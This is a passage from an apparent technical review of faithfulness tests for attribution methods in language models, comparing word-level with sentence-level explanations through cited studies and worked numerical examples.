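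This happens because the formula counts the last point, where everything has been removed, but omits the first, before anything has been removed. Shanklin and colleagues quote a version that counts both points and divides by N + 1, which gives 0.445 in both cases.

Whether AOPC counts the starting point, before any input is removed, can determine whether merging units seems to help. Edin and colleagues describe a linear model whose four inputs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing them in that order, which is the best possible, gives an AOPC of 0.75 if the starting point is excluded. Merging the first two inputs into one unit and the last two into another raises it to 0.85. If the starting point is included, the same merging lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.57.

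Edin and colleagues also show that interactions limit the score that even a perfect ranking can reach. In one of their models, either of two inputs is enough to produce 0.7 of the output, and either of two others produces the remaining 0.3. The best possible AOPC is 0.6, because the first deletion never changes the output. In a second model, both members of each pair are necessary, and the best possible AOPC is 0.925. Merging each pair into a single unit makes the best possible AOPC 0.85 for both models. Larger units therefore raise the score when the evidence inside them is redundant and lower it when every part is necessary, even though the rankings are perfect in every case.

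They rescale the score so that the worst possible order gets 0 and the best gets 1, because the limits differ so much between models. On the same dataset, the upper limit averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Comparing units also requires deciding which orders count as possible. If only sentence orders count, the review's best and worst scores are identical, and rescaling means dividing by zero. If word orders count too, and the curve includes its starting point, the sentence order gets exactly 0.5, the score of a random order, which is sensible for a ranking in which everything ties.

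Measuring both curves after the same numbers of deleted tokens makes the number of steps easier to control. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests attributions for models that read images as well as text, ranks the tokens and removes them in a fixed number of groups. It then rescales the curve between the intact and the fully altered input, and prevents it from rising after a fall. This last step can favor small units. In the earlier film review, deleting "not" lowered the probability of "negative" to 0.55, and deleting "good" as well raised it to 0.70. A curve that can't rise would stay at 0.55, so word-by-word deletion would keep credit for an effect that has partly disappeared. Deleting the whole sentence at once doesn't get that credit, because the probability goes straight to 0.70.

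### Damage to the grammar

Zaman and Belinkov distrusted deletion tests because they produce unnatural text. This is a bigger problem when units differ in size, since deleting one sentence from a review usually leaves it readable, but deleting 20 scattered words can make every sentence ungrammatical.

Broken grammar favors words on comprehensiveness, because any drop it causes adds to the drop caused by the missing evidence. It favors sentences on sufficiency, because a sentence on its own is still normal text, while 20 isolated words are not. Broken grammar alone could therefore make words score better on one test and sentences on the other, even if the two attributions were equally faithful.

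### What goes in place of the missing text

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations replace tokens with a neutral token, instead of deleting them, to keep the length stable. Whether this helps depends on the model. Some models, such as BERT, have a special mask token for hidden words, but GPT-2 doesn't, so Edin and colleagues substituted the token that marks the end of a text.

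Basu and Chakraborty (2026) show in *ICE* how much the replacement can matter. They kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution ranked highest, altered the rest and counted how often this selection preserved the prediction better than a random selection of the same size. Using the same attention scores from GPT-2 on short film reviews each time, the selection beat a random one 59.8% of the time when they deleted the other tokens, 12.9% when they replaced them with an "unknown" token and 13.4% when they replaced them with a padding token.

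They prefer to fill the gaps with tokens from other examples in the dataset, excluding tokens that reveal a label. In their illustration, an attribution for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words preserves 79% of the model's signal, while filling the gaps with "a" and "an" preserves 39%.

Infilling a deleted sentence with random tokens puts 20 words of gibberish in its place, so the text loses the readability that made sentence deletion attractive. Inserting a sentence from another review would keep the text readable, but might add a new opinion of the film.

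### Equal token budgets

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, tests a direct remedy for unequal amounts of text. The thesis compares three kinds of explanation: single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of spans (runs of neighboring tokens). Each pair links two parts of the input, such as a claim and the evidence for it. For each text, Sun counts the distinct tokens in the top k span pairs:

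θ = number of distinct tokens in the top k span pairs

Sun then extends the lists of single tokens and token pairs until they also cover θ tokens. Sun calls θ a dynamic threshold because it depends on the text. If the top three span pairs contain 12 distinct tokens, the single-token explanation consists of the 12 highest-scoring tokens.

Sun applied this to two classifiers, BERT and BART, on two datasets with three attribution methods, for 12 comparisons in total. The test masked tokens and recorded how often the predicted label changed. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven comparisons, and token pairs had the best in the other five. Span pairs had the best sufficiency in seven comparisons, while single tokens had the best in three.

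Sun explains the split by the content of the spans. Comprehensiveness is lower because the spans contain tokens that don't contribute to the prediction, and sufficiency is better because the spans are coherent. This is plausible, but damage to the text alone could produce the same split, and equal budgets don't control for that damage. Sun used only one kind of replacement, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Basu and Chakraborty criticize an earlier publication of this work for treating the choice of replacement as incidental.

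The budgets may not remove the effect of step size either. According to the thesis's appendix, the test adds one piece of explanation at a time until it reaches the matched total, and averages over the stages. With a total of 12 tokens, single tokens would go through 12 stages, starting from one token, while three span pairs would go through three, starting from perhaps four tokens. The average stage would include 6.5 tokens for single tokens and eight for span pairs. This difference helps the spans on both tests, so it makes the comprehensiveness result for single tokens more convincing and the sufficiency result for spans less convincing. Matching the number of tokens at every stage would fix the problem.

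Even when the budget is perfectly matched, a sentence uses some of it on words like "the" and "of". Counting those words against the sentence is fair if the aim is to locate the evidence in as few words as possible, but strange if the aim is to find the sentence a reader should check.

### Equal retained information

Some tests have no cut-off. Zhao and Aletras propose a soft version of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that randomly sets some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero, in proportion to the token's score. An important token loses more of its embedding in the comprehensiveness test and less in the sufficiency test. To check for an improvement, they measured how often each test rated a real attribution as more faithful than random scores. The soft version raised the rate from 39.4% to 52.9% for comprehensiveness and from 34.9% to 46.2% for sufficiency. These rates are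 low, although ties count as failures. The check also relies on real attributions being more faithful than random ones, which isn't always true.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that the amount of text kept in a soft test varies with the attribution's scores. This can complicate a comparison of units, even though nobody has to decide how many words or sentences to remove. In the version they studied, a token with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of staying in the input, so the expected share of tokens kept equals the average score. An attribution that gives high scores to everything therefore keeps more text.

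On a set of long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, and Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, kept 62. Three standard gradient methods kept between 18 and 21. Grad-ELLM had the best soft sufficiency score, 0.138, followed by the random scores at 0.132. Both beat every established method in the comparison.

Their remedy is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average reaches a target π:

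(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. This preserves the ranking. They repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve. With this control, random scores came last of nine methods on average sufficiency for both of the language models they tested. The results for comprehensiveness were less reassuring: on average, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods also did better than random only when more than half of the text was involved. Huang and Chan aren't sure whether the models need that much context or the attributions rank their top words badly.

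Huang and Chan compared methods, not unit sizes. One could apply their control to sentences by giving every word its sentence's score, but a separate coin toss for each word would remove scattered words instead of whole sentences. Tossing once per sentence fixes this and keeps the expected amount of text the same, but the actual amount varies more. If every score is 0.5, the 100-word review keeps 50 words on average either way, with a standard deviation of five words for separate tosses and 22 for whole sentences. A model's output rarely changes in proportion to the amount of text, so this extra variation could affect the score.

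### Comparison with random selections

A random selection of the same size is a more general control, because removing it deletes the same amount of text and, if it is chosen well, does similar damage. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each faithfulness score by the score of a random baseline, so a ratio above one is better than random. In the 100-word review, removing the top word lowers the output by 0.14 and removing an average word lowers it by 0.0089, a ratio of about 16. Removing the top sentence lowers the output by 0.178, but so does removing any other sentence, so its ratio is one. The top word therefore scores higher than the top sentence on this measure, although the sentence scored higher in the top-unit test.

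Basu and Chakraborty combine random selections with more than one way of altering the text. Their basic measure is the share of the model's signal that a selection R preserves:

retention = [ s(R kept, rest altered) − s(empty input) ] / [ s(x) − s(empty input) ]

The test compares the explanation's retention with that of 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of these selections that the explanation beats. The test covered seven language models and four English tasks, with attention and gradient attributions, once deleting the unselected tokens and once infilling them.

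With deletion, the explanation did worse than random in 18 of the 56 combinations. Most of these were gradient attributions that picked out words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Switching from deletion to infilling moved five of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. The win rate changed most for a small Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another, falling from 86.4% to 42.6%. Neither method is consistently stricter. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with infilling, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves so little of it intact.

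They also compared win rates with raw scores for explanations that select whole steps of a model's written reasoning. The two measures conflicted on comprehensiveness in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those the raw score was favorable and the win rate wasn't. In one case the raw score was 0.86 but the win rate was only 20%. Removing almost any steps damaged the output, so a large drop was weak evidence that the explanation had chosen the right ones.

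A comparison of units needs random selections that match in shape as well as size. Sentences should be compared with other sentences, and scattered words with other scattered words, or the grammar problem returns. Rezaee and colleagues use random sentences as the baseline for their sentence attributions. Their score is how well the text survives with only the selected sentences, minus how well it survives without them. Random selections scored below zero. Rezaee and colleagues also warn that a generator can often produce plausible text from memory after the evidence is deleted, which limits what any deletion can show.

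But short texts contain few sentences. In a review with five sentences, a random pick has a one-in-five chance of being the best sentence. By contrast, there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 words out of 100. Win rates for sentences are therefore much coarser, and only results averaged over many texts can support a firm conclusion.

Basu and Chakraborty also have some preliminary evidence that the choice of unit changes the result. On 50 school mathematics problems, they removed parts of three models' written reasoning to test whether the models needed them. For a DeepSeek model, the win rate was 0.13 with tokens and 0.80 with whole steps. For a small Qwen model, it was 0.48 with tokens and 0.08 with steps. Measured with tokens, the Qwen model depended more on its written reasoning than the DeepSeek model did, but the order reversed with steps. They conclude that granularity is one of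 the choices that define the intervention, like deletion or infilling. If so, testing at a second unit size is as necessary as testing with a second kind of replacement.

### Sound tests with opposite winners

Eliminating every confound still wouldn't guarantee a single answer. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has four inputs and an output of 20. Removing each input on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Removing the first two together lowers it by 14, and removing the last two together lowers it by 19. The last two are mostly redundant, like "dull and tedious" in the earlier example.

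An attribution of 12, 3, 2 and 1 gets a perfect score on infidelity, the average squared error when the scores are used to predict the effect of removing each input alone. But an attribution that ranks the last two inputs highest scores best on comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers the output by 19, while removing the first two lowers it by 14. A third attribution, which ranks the second and third inputs highest, scores best on sufficiency. The tests can disagree without any of them being faulty, because they measure the effects of different removals and the model's inputs interact.

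Suppose the four inputs are words, with the first two forming sentence A and the last two forming sentence B. Scoring the sentences directly gives 14 for A and 19 for B, but adding up the word scores gives 15 for A and 3 for B, which reverses the order. The table gives the average squared error of each attribution on each kind of removal.

| | Removing one word | Removing one sentence |
|---|---|---|
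| Word scores, added up for sentences | 0 | 128.5 |
| Sentence scores, split equally among words | 42.4 | 0 |

Each attribution is perfect for removals of its own size and poor for the other. In the 100-word review, the word scores did better when both attributions had the same budget, but here the sentence scores do. With two words to remove, the word scores select sentence A and the sentence scores select sentence B. B has a comprehensiveness of 19 against A's 14, and a sufficiency of 14 against A's 19, where lower is better. B is therefore the better choice on both measures, even though the word scores contain no errors about single words.

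Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of scores could mean different things. It could mean that removing a unit would change the output by a certain amount, or that the top units are enough by themselves to produce the output. Test designers settle the meaning when they choose which altered inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favor and how to combine the results. Choosing the inputs includes choosing the unit, and the purpose of the explanation has to justify that choice.

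They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling applicants why they were refused credit. The procedure groups related data into factors and ranks the factors by Shapley value. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons mentions only late payments and inquiries, although correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4. If the bank had grouped credit history and credit use into one factor, that factor would have scored 4 and come first. An applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly would then have had a reason to check it.

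## Is a coarser explanation at least as faithful?

The credit applicant was better off when the bank merged two factors into one, because the notice then listed a reason that was hidden when the bank scored the factors separately. But this example doesn't show that merging small units into larger ones always makes an explanation at least as faithful.

Two papers that argue for sentence scores stop short of that. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, recommend them for text classifiers because they are more stable and easier to read, but conclude only that token scores aren't the best choice in every situation. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, also favor sentences, yet suggest that words may be better for short texts such as tweets. Still, a general argument is easy to build from reasons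 like theirs:

1. A coarse explanation contains fewer claims, so it can be wrong in fewer ways.
2. The true scores of the tokens in a sentence add up to the true score of the sentence.
3. Errors in token scores average out over a sentence.
4. Removing whole sentences leaves more natural text than removing scattered words, so the model's response to it is more meaningful.

Each of these premises holds in some cases and fails in others.

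### Fewer claims

Some explanations only point to where the evidence is, and a coarser version of such an explanation is at least as faithful. If the word "not" is evidence for the label, the sentence containing it also contains evidence, so pointing to the sentence is correct whenever pointing to the word is.

It can even make large units look better than they are. In the citation study by Wang and colleagues, precision was the share of cited chunks that contained something relevant to the model's statement. One chunk of eight sentences got full precision if any part of it was relevant, but eight separately cited sentences got full precision only if all eight were relevant. The amount of cited text was the same in both cases, so part of the advantage of larger chunks may come from the scoring rule. (Recall, their other measure, doesn't have this problem because it judges all the cited text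 together.)

Scores are different because sentence scores and token scores describe the effects of different edits. In the film review, the second sentence's score of 0.20 is for deleting the whole sentence, while the scores for "not" and "good" are for two other edits. Either set of scores could therefore be right while the other was wrong.

A coarser explanation would be at least as faithful if explanations were complete. A table of the classifier's output for every subset of the review's 12 words has 4,096 rows, and eight of those rows correspond to subsets made of whole sentences. If the full table is correct, so are those eight rows. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) uses this kind of reasoning to bound how much attributions can change when the input changes slightly. Its bound covers every subset of the input, so it also covers subsets made of whole groups,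 and may be tighter for them. But an attribution is a short summary of the table, and a summary of all 4,096 rows does not contain a summary of the eight.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise test for whether a coarse description of a system is correct. The test groups the system's detailed variables into clusters and uses a rule to translate the state of each cluster into the value of one coarse variable. We can then predict what an intervention does either by intervening on the detailed system and translating the result, or by translating the intervention and applying it to the coarse description. The description is an exact abstraction if both methods give the same answer for every intervention that the rule can translate.

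"The acting is not good" has five words, each present or absent, so it has 32 possible states. A sentence attribution uses only two of them, with all the words present or all absent. Geiger and colleagues allow this because their translation rule may leave some states undefined, but the description then doesn't cover a review that lacks only "not". Calling the sentence "intact" if every word is present and "damaged" otherwise would cover all 32 states. This description makes fewer claims than a list of word scores, but it fails the test because no single prediction for "damaged" could be right: the probability of "negative" is 0.55 without "not", 0.88 without "good" and 0.70 without the whole sentence.

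Merging can also introduce errors into an account that had none. Geiger and colleagues compare a program that adds two whole numbers with a coarse version that handles only multiples of ten. Given 17 and 25, the program gets 42, which rounds down to 40, but the coarse version adds 10 and 20 to get 30. The coarse version is ten too low whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, so its average error is 4.5.

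In other cases the coarse description is right. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. If the bird had learned to peck only at crimson, it would be misleading to say that it pecked because the target was red. The right level of detail depends on what the bird has learned, and whether to score words or sentences likewise depends on the model.

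Exact abstraction is rare in practice, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version. It requires a measure of similarity, a choice of which interventions to test and how often, and a way to summarize the results. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly defines faithfulness relative to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. An attribution's scores must predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance, and the model's training must have prepared it for the altered inputs.

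In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that an attribution's meaning depends partly on which features can receive a score. In one example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chient est noir". The French words already generated get most of the credit for "noir" if they can receive scores, but "black" gets most of it if only the prompt can. Nguyen concludes that a faithfulness test should alter only the features that could receive scores.

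Nguyen's examples vary which tokens are eligible but not the size of the units. If we applied the rule to unit size too, we would test word attributions only by removing words and sentence attributions only by removing sentences. It would then make no sense to call one "at least as faithful" as the other, because that comparison requires a shared test. The choice of shared test can also determine the result.

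### Scores that add up

Zafar and colleagues rely on the second premise when they add up token scores from SHAP and integrated gradients to get sentence scores. They justify this by noting that each method's scores add up to the model's output, and by assuming that features are independent. Interactions between features can make the premise false, as in the fraud message.

Real methods only estimate token scores, so adding up the estimates also adds up their errors, even if the true token scores did add up to the true sentence scores.

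### Errors that average out

When Tang and colleagues score whole sentences, they use averaging to dilute attention spikes on punctuation, since a single spike can dominate a word-sized unit. They report that in a trial on 20 conversations, sentences did better than words for plain attention and for a version with learned weights for the attention heads, but that the effect of unit size depended on the method.

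A simple calculation, derived here with invented figures, shows the limits of averaging. Suppose one token in a 25-token sentence has a true score of 1 and the others have true scores of zero. Every estimated score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The decisive token stands out clearly, because its score is five times the typical error. Summing gives the sentence a true score of 1, but the standard deviation of the error is now

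√25 × 0.2 = 1.0

so the error is typically as large as the score. Taking the mean doesn't help. It cuts the error to 0.04, but it also cuts the true score to 0.04.

Averaging works when the evidence is spread out. If all 25 tokens have a true score of 0.2, each one is hard to tell from noise, but their sum is 5 and its error is still 1.0. When k of the n tokens in a sentence share the evidence equally, the sentence's sum is clearer than a single token's score only if k is larger than √n, so a 25-token sentence needs at least six such tokens.

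The maximum has the opposite weakness. The table shows how often a sentence with evidence would outscore an equally long sentence without any, if the errors follow a bell curve.

| Pooled score | One token scores 1 | All 25 tokens score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or mean | 76% | over 99% |
| Maximum | over 99% | about 92% |

The dilution is worse when the target is also a sentence. Walker and Ewetz average over every pairing of a token in the source sentence with a token in the generated one, which is 500 scores for sentences of 25 and 20 tokens. If one pairing carried all the influence and the errors were the same as before, that pairing's score would be five times its typical error, but the average of all 500 scores would be 0.22 times the average's typical error.

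These calculations assume independent errors. SHAP scores must add up to the model's output, so their errors cancel over the whole text, but this reduces the error for individual sentences very little. In a text with ten 25-token sentences, the error of each sentence's sum would fall only from 1.0 to about 0.95.

Systematic errors don't average out. Leave-one-out gives both "dull" and "tedious" a score of zero, and the average of two zeros is zero. Spikes on punctuation are also systematic, since nearly every sentence ends with a punctuation mark. Averaging divides the spike by the number of tokens in the sentence, which favors short sentences, since a five-token sentence keeps a fifth of the spike and a 40-token sentence keeps a fortieth. Summing would add roughly the same amount to every sentence, which wouldn't change their ranking.

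Zafar and colleagues measured how noisy SHAP scores are. They ran the method ten times on the same text and checked how much the top 25% of tokens or sentences overlapped between runs, for four trained classifiers on each of three datasets. When they scored sentences directly, the typical overlap was higher than for tokens in all 12 cases, by 12 to 67 percentage points. When they added up token scores to get sentence scores, the ranking was usually less stable than for tokens, with lower overlap in eight cases, equal overlap in one and higher overlap in three.

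Direct scores are probably stable for a different reason, which is that there is less to estimate. The film reviews in the study average ten sentences, which makes 1,024 possible subsets. Zafar and colleagues used more than 2,000 samples per text, enough to cover every subset of sentences but only a tiny fraction of the subsets of 232 words. The gain was also smaller for Wikipedia articles, which average 117 sentences. Stability isn't the same as faithfulness, though, since a method that gave the same wrong scores every time would have perfect overlap.

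### More natural text

Rychener and colleagues found that removing a sentence usually leaves a text closer to ordinary text than removing scattered words does. To show why this matters, they imagine a classifier that judges the sentiment of every natural text correctly but gives the opposite answer if a text has no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" flips the label, so "was" gets a high score even though it expresses no sentiment. They argue that such an explanation doesn't reflect how the classifier behaves on natural text.

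That is a good objection if the purpose is to explain ordinary predictions. But the score correctly measures the effect of the edit, and an engineer looking for bugs would want to know that a missing verb reverses the answer. Whether the explanation is faithful depends, again, on which interventions count.

The advantage of sentences also depends on how developers trained the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes masked diffusion models, which learn to restore text after each token has been masked at random with some probability. Almost every masked training text has gaps scattered through it, and a text with one complete sentence masked and everything else intact is unusual. Masking whole sentences therefore may not give these models more familiar input than masking scattered tokens.

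Results also depend on whether text is deleted or replaced. In tests of gradient attributions on Hindi text, Basu and Chakraborty found that switching from deletion to replacement raised the win rate against random selections from 65.4% to 68.8% for GPT-2 but lowered it to 35.1% for a Llama model.

If the text still reads naturally after a sentence is removed, the measured effect of removing it is more relevant to normal use, but the sentence scores are no better at predicting what happens when several sentences are missing.

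### The best possible scores

Two inequalities, derived here from the definitions of the tests, show why no unit size can win every comparison.

Suppose a test allows the removal of B tokens, and some set of whole sentences contains exactly B tokens. Every such set of sentences is also a set of B tokens, so

largest drop from removing any B tokens ≥ largest drop from removing whole sentences with B tokens in total

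In the 100-word review, the best 20 words lowered the output by 0.73 and the best sentence lowered it by 0.178. The same reasoning applies to sufficiency, since any set of sentences one could keep is also a set of tokens one could keep. It also applies to rankings, because a word ranking can copy the best sentence ranking by listing all the words of the top sentence, then all the words of the next one, and so on. The two rankings have removed the same text at the end of each sentence, so the best word ranking can't do worse at those points.

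The second inequality applies to tests that remove only whole sentences. Adding up token scores gives one number per sentence, and these numbers form an additive surrogate over sentences. The best-fitting sentence scores are the best of all such surrogates, so

error of the best-fitting sentence scores ≤ error of pooled token scores

If we keep each of the fraud message's two sentences with probability 1/2, an additive formula that gives each sentence a score of 1/2 explains 67% of the variation in the filter's output, which is the most any additive formula can explain. The summed word scores of 2/3 and 1/3 explain 59%, even with the best constant term.

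Token scores could always match the best sentence scores if each sentence's whole score went to its first token and the other tokens got zero. But these would be very poor token scores, and a method designed to predict the effects of removing tokens is unlikely to produce them.

Both inequalities are about the best possible scores, which real methods may not find. The 100-word review has too many sets of 20 words to try them all, so methods usually take the highest-scoring tokens. This can miss words that matter mainly in combination, as it did in the earlier four-word example, where the word scores selected the wrong sentence.

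Sun's experiment suggests that this happens with real models, because span pairs often had the best sufficiency even with equal token budgets. Every set of spans is also a set of tokens, so the single-token attributions must have missed sets that would have done at least as well, unless the difference in step size produced these results.

A wider choice of tokens also includes more sets that score well on a deletion test for the wrong reason. For the classifier that reverses its answer when verbs are missing, the best set to remove might contain only verbs. That set would score very well without showing why the classifier judges ordinary reviews as it does.

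Results from Zafar and colleagues fit both inequalities. They measured the average flip share, which is the share of the text they had to remove before the prediction changed. The ranges cover four classifiers on three datasets, all explained with SHAP.

| Scores | Share of text removed |
|---|---|
| Tokens | 15–39% |
| Sentences, scored directly | 50–65% |
| Sentences, from summed token scores | 62–72% |

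Tokens needed the least text in all 12 cases, and directly scored sentences always needed less than sentences with summed scores. Tokens may have done better partly because removing them breaks the grammar. That can't explain the gap between the two kinds of sentence score, because both tests removed whole sentences.

### When a sum of scores fits

Sentence scores can fit a sum better or worse than word scores, as two further examples derived here show. Keeping many interacting words together in a sentence can improve the fit, and ContextCite did predict better with sentences than with words.

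In the first example, the output is 1 if two words in the same sentence are both present and 0 otherwise. If we keep each word independently with probability 1/2, the best additive formula gives each word a score of 1/2 and explains 2/3 of the variation in the output. If we instead keep or remove the whole sentence, the two words always appear or disappear together, so a single sentence score explains all of it.

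The share that word scores explain also depends on how much text is removed. If each word is kept with probability p, the share is 2p/(1 + p), which is 67% when half the words stay and 95% when nine out of ten do. Removing only a few words can therefore hide an interaction that removing more would reveal.

In the second example, a text has two sentences of 50 words each, and all 100 words are equally informative. The output rises by 1 for each word present until it reaches 60, and then stays there. Keeping each word with probability one half nearly always leaves between 40 and 60 words. The output still rises by 1 per word in this range, so word scores explain more than 99% of the variation. Keeping or removing whole sentences leaves 0, 50 or 100 words, with outputs of 0, 50 and 60. A sentence adds 50 to the output when the other is absent but 10 when it is present, so the best sentence scores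 explain only about 82% of the variation.

| Text left | Actual output | Predicted from word scores | Predicted from sentence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| One sentence | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Both sentences | 60 | 99 | 70 |

The word scores explain over 99% of the variation in their own test but are badly wrong about the complete text. Random word removal almost never leaves more than 65 words, so longer texts have very little effect on the fit. The sentence scores fit their own test less well but are closer for the complete text.

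*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves related results for models that predict by adding up contributions from parts of the input. If each contribution comes from a single feature, no choice of contributions can reproduce certain simple functions, and the minimum total error calculated in the paper grew exponentially with the number of features. Contributions from groups of features can bring the error to zero, but only if the groups match the sets of features that interact.

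The smallest version of one of the functions in You et al. has three words, a, b and c. The output gains 1 if a and b are both present, and another 1 if b and c are both present. Over all eight subsets, the best possible word scores have a total error of 2 (also derived here). A single score for all three words also has a total error of at least 2, because it can't account for the output when only one pair is present. Scoring the two pairs separately has no error, but the pairs overlap at b, and sentences don't overlap. You et al. therefore have a network learn the groups for each input. Fixed units such as sentences match a model's interactions only by chance, or because writers tend to put related words in the same sentence.

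### The opposite assumption

Wang and colleagues observe that existing methods for generating citations are implicitly based on the assumption that finer explanations are better. In a survey of desirable properties of explanations, *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note that faithfulness is often in tension with compactness. This does not imply that a coarse explanation gives up faithfulness to save the reader effort, because they define compactness by the effort an explanation demands, and three highlighted sentences can take longer to read than three highlighted words.

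*TokenShapley* concludes that token-level attribution was more effective on a dataset of 197 examples in which the correct source passages are known. The paper's method was 82% to 85% accurate for three language models. A method based on average token representations got 62% to 71% in the same tests, and one that compares sentence embeddings got 70%. But neither of these computes Shapley values, so the experiment compared different methods as well as different unit sizes. It also measured whether the attributions found the right passages, rather than their influence on the model.

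A finer explanation is not always at least as faithful as a coarser one, for the same reasons that the reverse does not always hold. A list of word scores contains more claims than a list of sentence scores, but none of them is about removing a whole sentence. The leave-one-out scores for "dull" and "tedious" are both correct, but their sum does not equal the effect of removing the whole sentence. Scores for small units are also noisier when the evidence is spread thinly over many words, and measuring them often requires unnatural texts. The first inequality does not show that finer explanations are always at least as faithful, because it guarantees only that a good set of tokens exists.

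Basu and Chakraborty's results for other languages don't follow either rule. GPT-2's tokenizer expands Hindi text 8.1-fold and French text only 1.8-fold, so its tokens are much smaller in Hindi. Basu and Chakraborty suspect that splitting words this way can dilute the scores of meaningful words. Yet gradient attributions beat random selections 66% of the time in Hindi and only 15.8% of the time in French. The two datasets also differ in content, so this doesn't show that smaller tokens help, but tokenization alone clearly doesn't determine faithfulness.

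Subhash and colleagues point out that different people can tolerate different mistakes in an explanation. A loan applicant needs a short list of items that would each make a difference if changed. A scientist studying a model that predicts protein interactions may prefer a longer list with some irrelevant items, because a missing item could be a missed discovery. Highlighting a whole sentence usually includes words that had no effect, while highlighting single words risks leaving out something the prediction depended on. So for the same model and prediction, the scientist might reasonably choose sentence-level highlighting even though the applicant would need word-level highlighting.

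## Words against sentences in text classifiers

Two research groups compared words with sentences directly in 2020 and 2021, when the leading text classifiers were BERT and its relatives. Rychener and colleagues tested whether sentences are better units for methods that delete text. Zafar and colleagues tested whether sentences give more reliable scores and more useful highlights. Both groups favored sentences, but words are still a common default. For example, *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformers, offers tokens, words and sentences as units and uses words by default. The models in both studies are now dated, and later work has mostly repeated only parts of the comparison.

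### Texts with words missing

BERT condenses each text into a list of numbers, an embedding, from which a classifier can choose a label. Rychener and colleagues took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and made two altered versions of each, one without a random sentence and one without the same number of scattered words. They then measured how far each set of altered embeddings lay from the originals, using the Wasserstein distance:

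W(P, Q) = min E‖x − y‖

Here x is an embedding of an altered text, y is an embedding of an original, and the minimum is over all ways of matching the two sets. If each set were a pile of earth, W would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. Deleting words gave a W of 8.6, and deleting a sentence gave 4.1.

Sentences in these passages average 27 words, and removing that many scattered words is a drastic edit, so they also tried removing only five. They trained a simple classifier to tell the embeddings of altered texts from those of originals, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The ranges cover Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, newspaper articles and Reddit posts.

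| Language model | Five words deleted | One sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79–81% | 57–59% |
| DistilBERT | 78–79% | 56–57% |
| RoBERTa | 86–87% | 70–76% |
| ELECTRA | 91–92% | 60–61% |

Five missing words were easier to detect than a missing sentence in every case. But a missing sentence was still fairly easy to detect for RoBERTa, so deleting sentences can produce text that is abnormal for some models.

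An unusual embedding doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer, and Rychener and colleagues didn't check how accurate classifiers were on the altered texts. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) ran a similar test in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, then compared the accuracy of normally trained BERT models with that of models also trained on such shortened texts. The extra training raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The same information was missing in both cases, so much of the original loss must have come from unfamiliarity with the format.

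Hase and colleagues conclude more broadly from this that a model that has never seen a text full of gaps hasn't learned how to respond to one, so its response depends partly on the random numbers that started its training. Most people would not expect an explanation to depend on that. In a faithfulness test on a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the tokens LIME ranked highest lowered the normally trained model's confidence by an average of 52 points, but that of the model with extra training by only 36. Some of the large drops that make token attributions look faithful may therefore occur because the model wasn't trained on texts with gaps. Hase and colleagues didn't delete whole sentences, and their remedy is to change the training, so their work doesn't settle whether words or sentences are the better unit.

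The concern also applies to models newer than the early BERT ones. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) trained ModernBERT to predict from a discharge summary whether a patient had a long hospital stay. They wrote a short note about an imaginary patient with chest pain and used LIME to produce 500 versions with random words masked. The classifier gave 86 of these (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 of a long stay, although many were barely readable. Miok and colleagues consider this a fundamental flaw in methods like LIME. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because one of the garbled notes they print still mentions the patient's age, diabetes and nitroglycerin, any of which could reasonably suggest a long stay.

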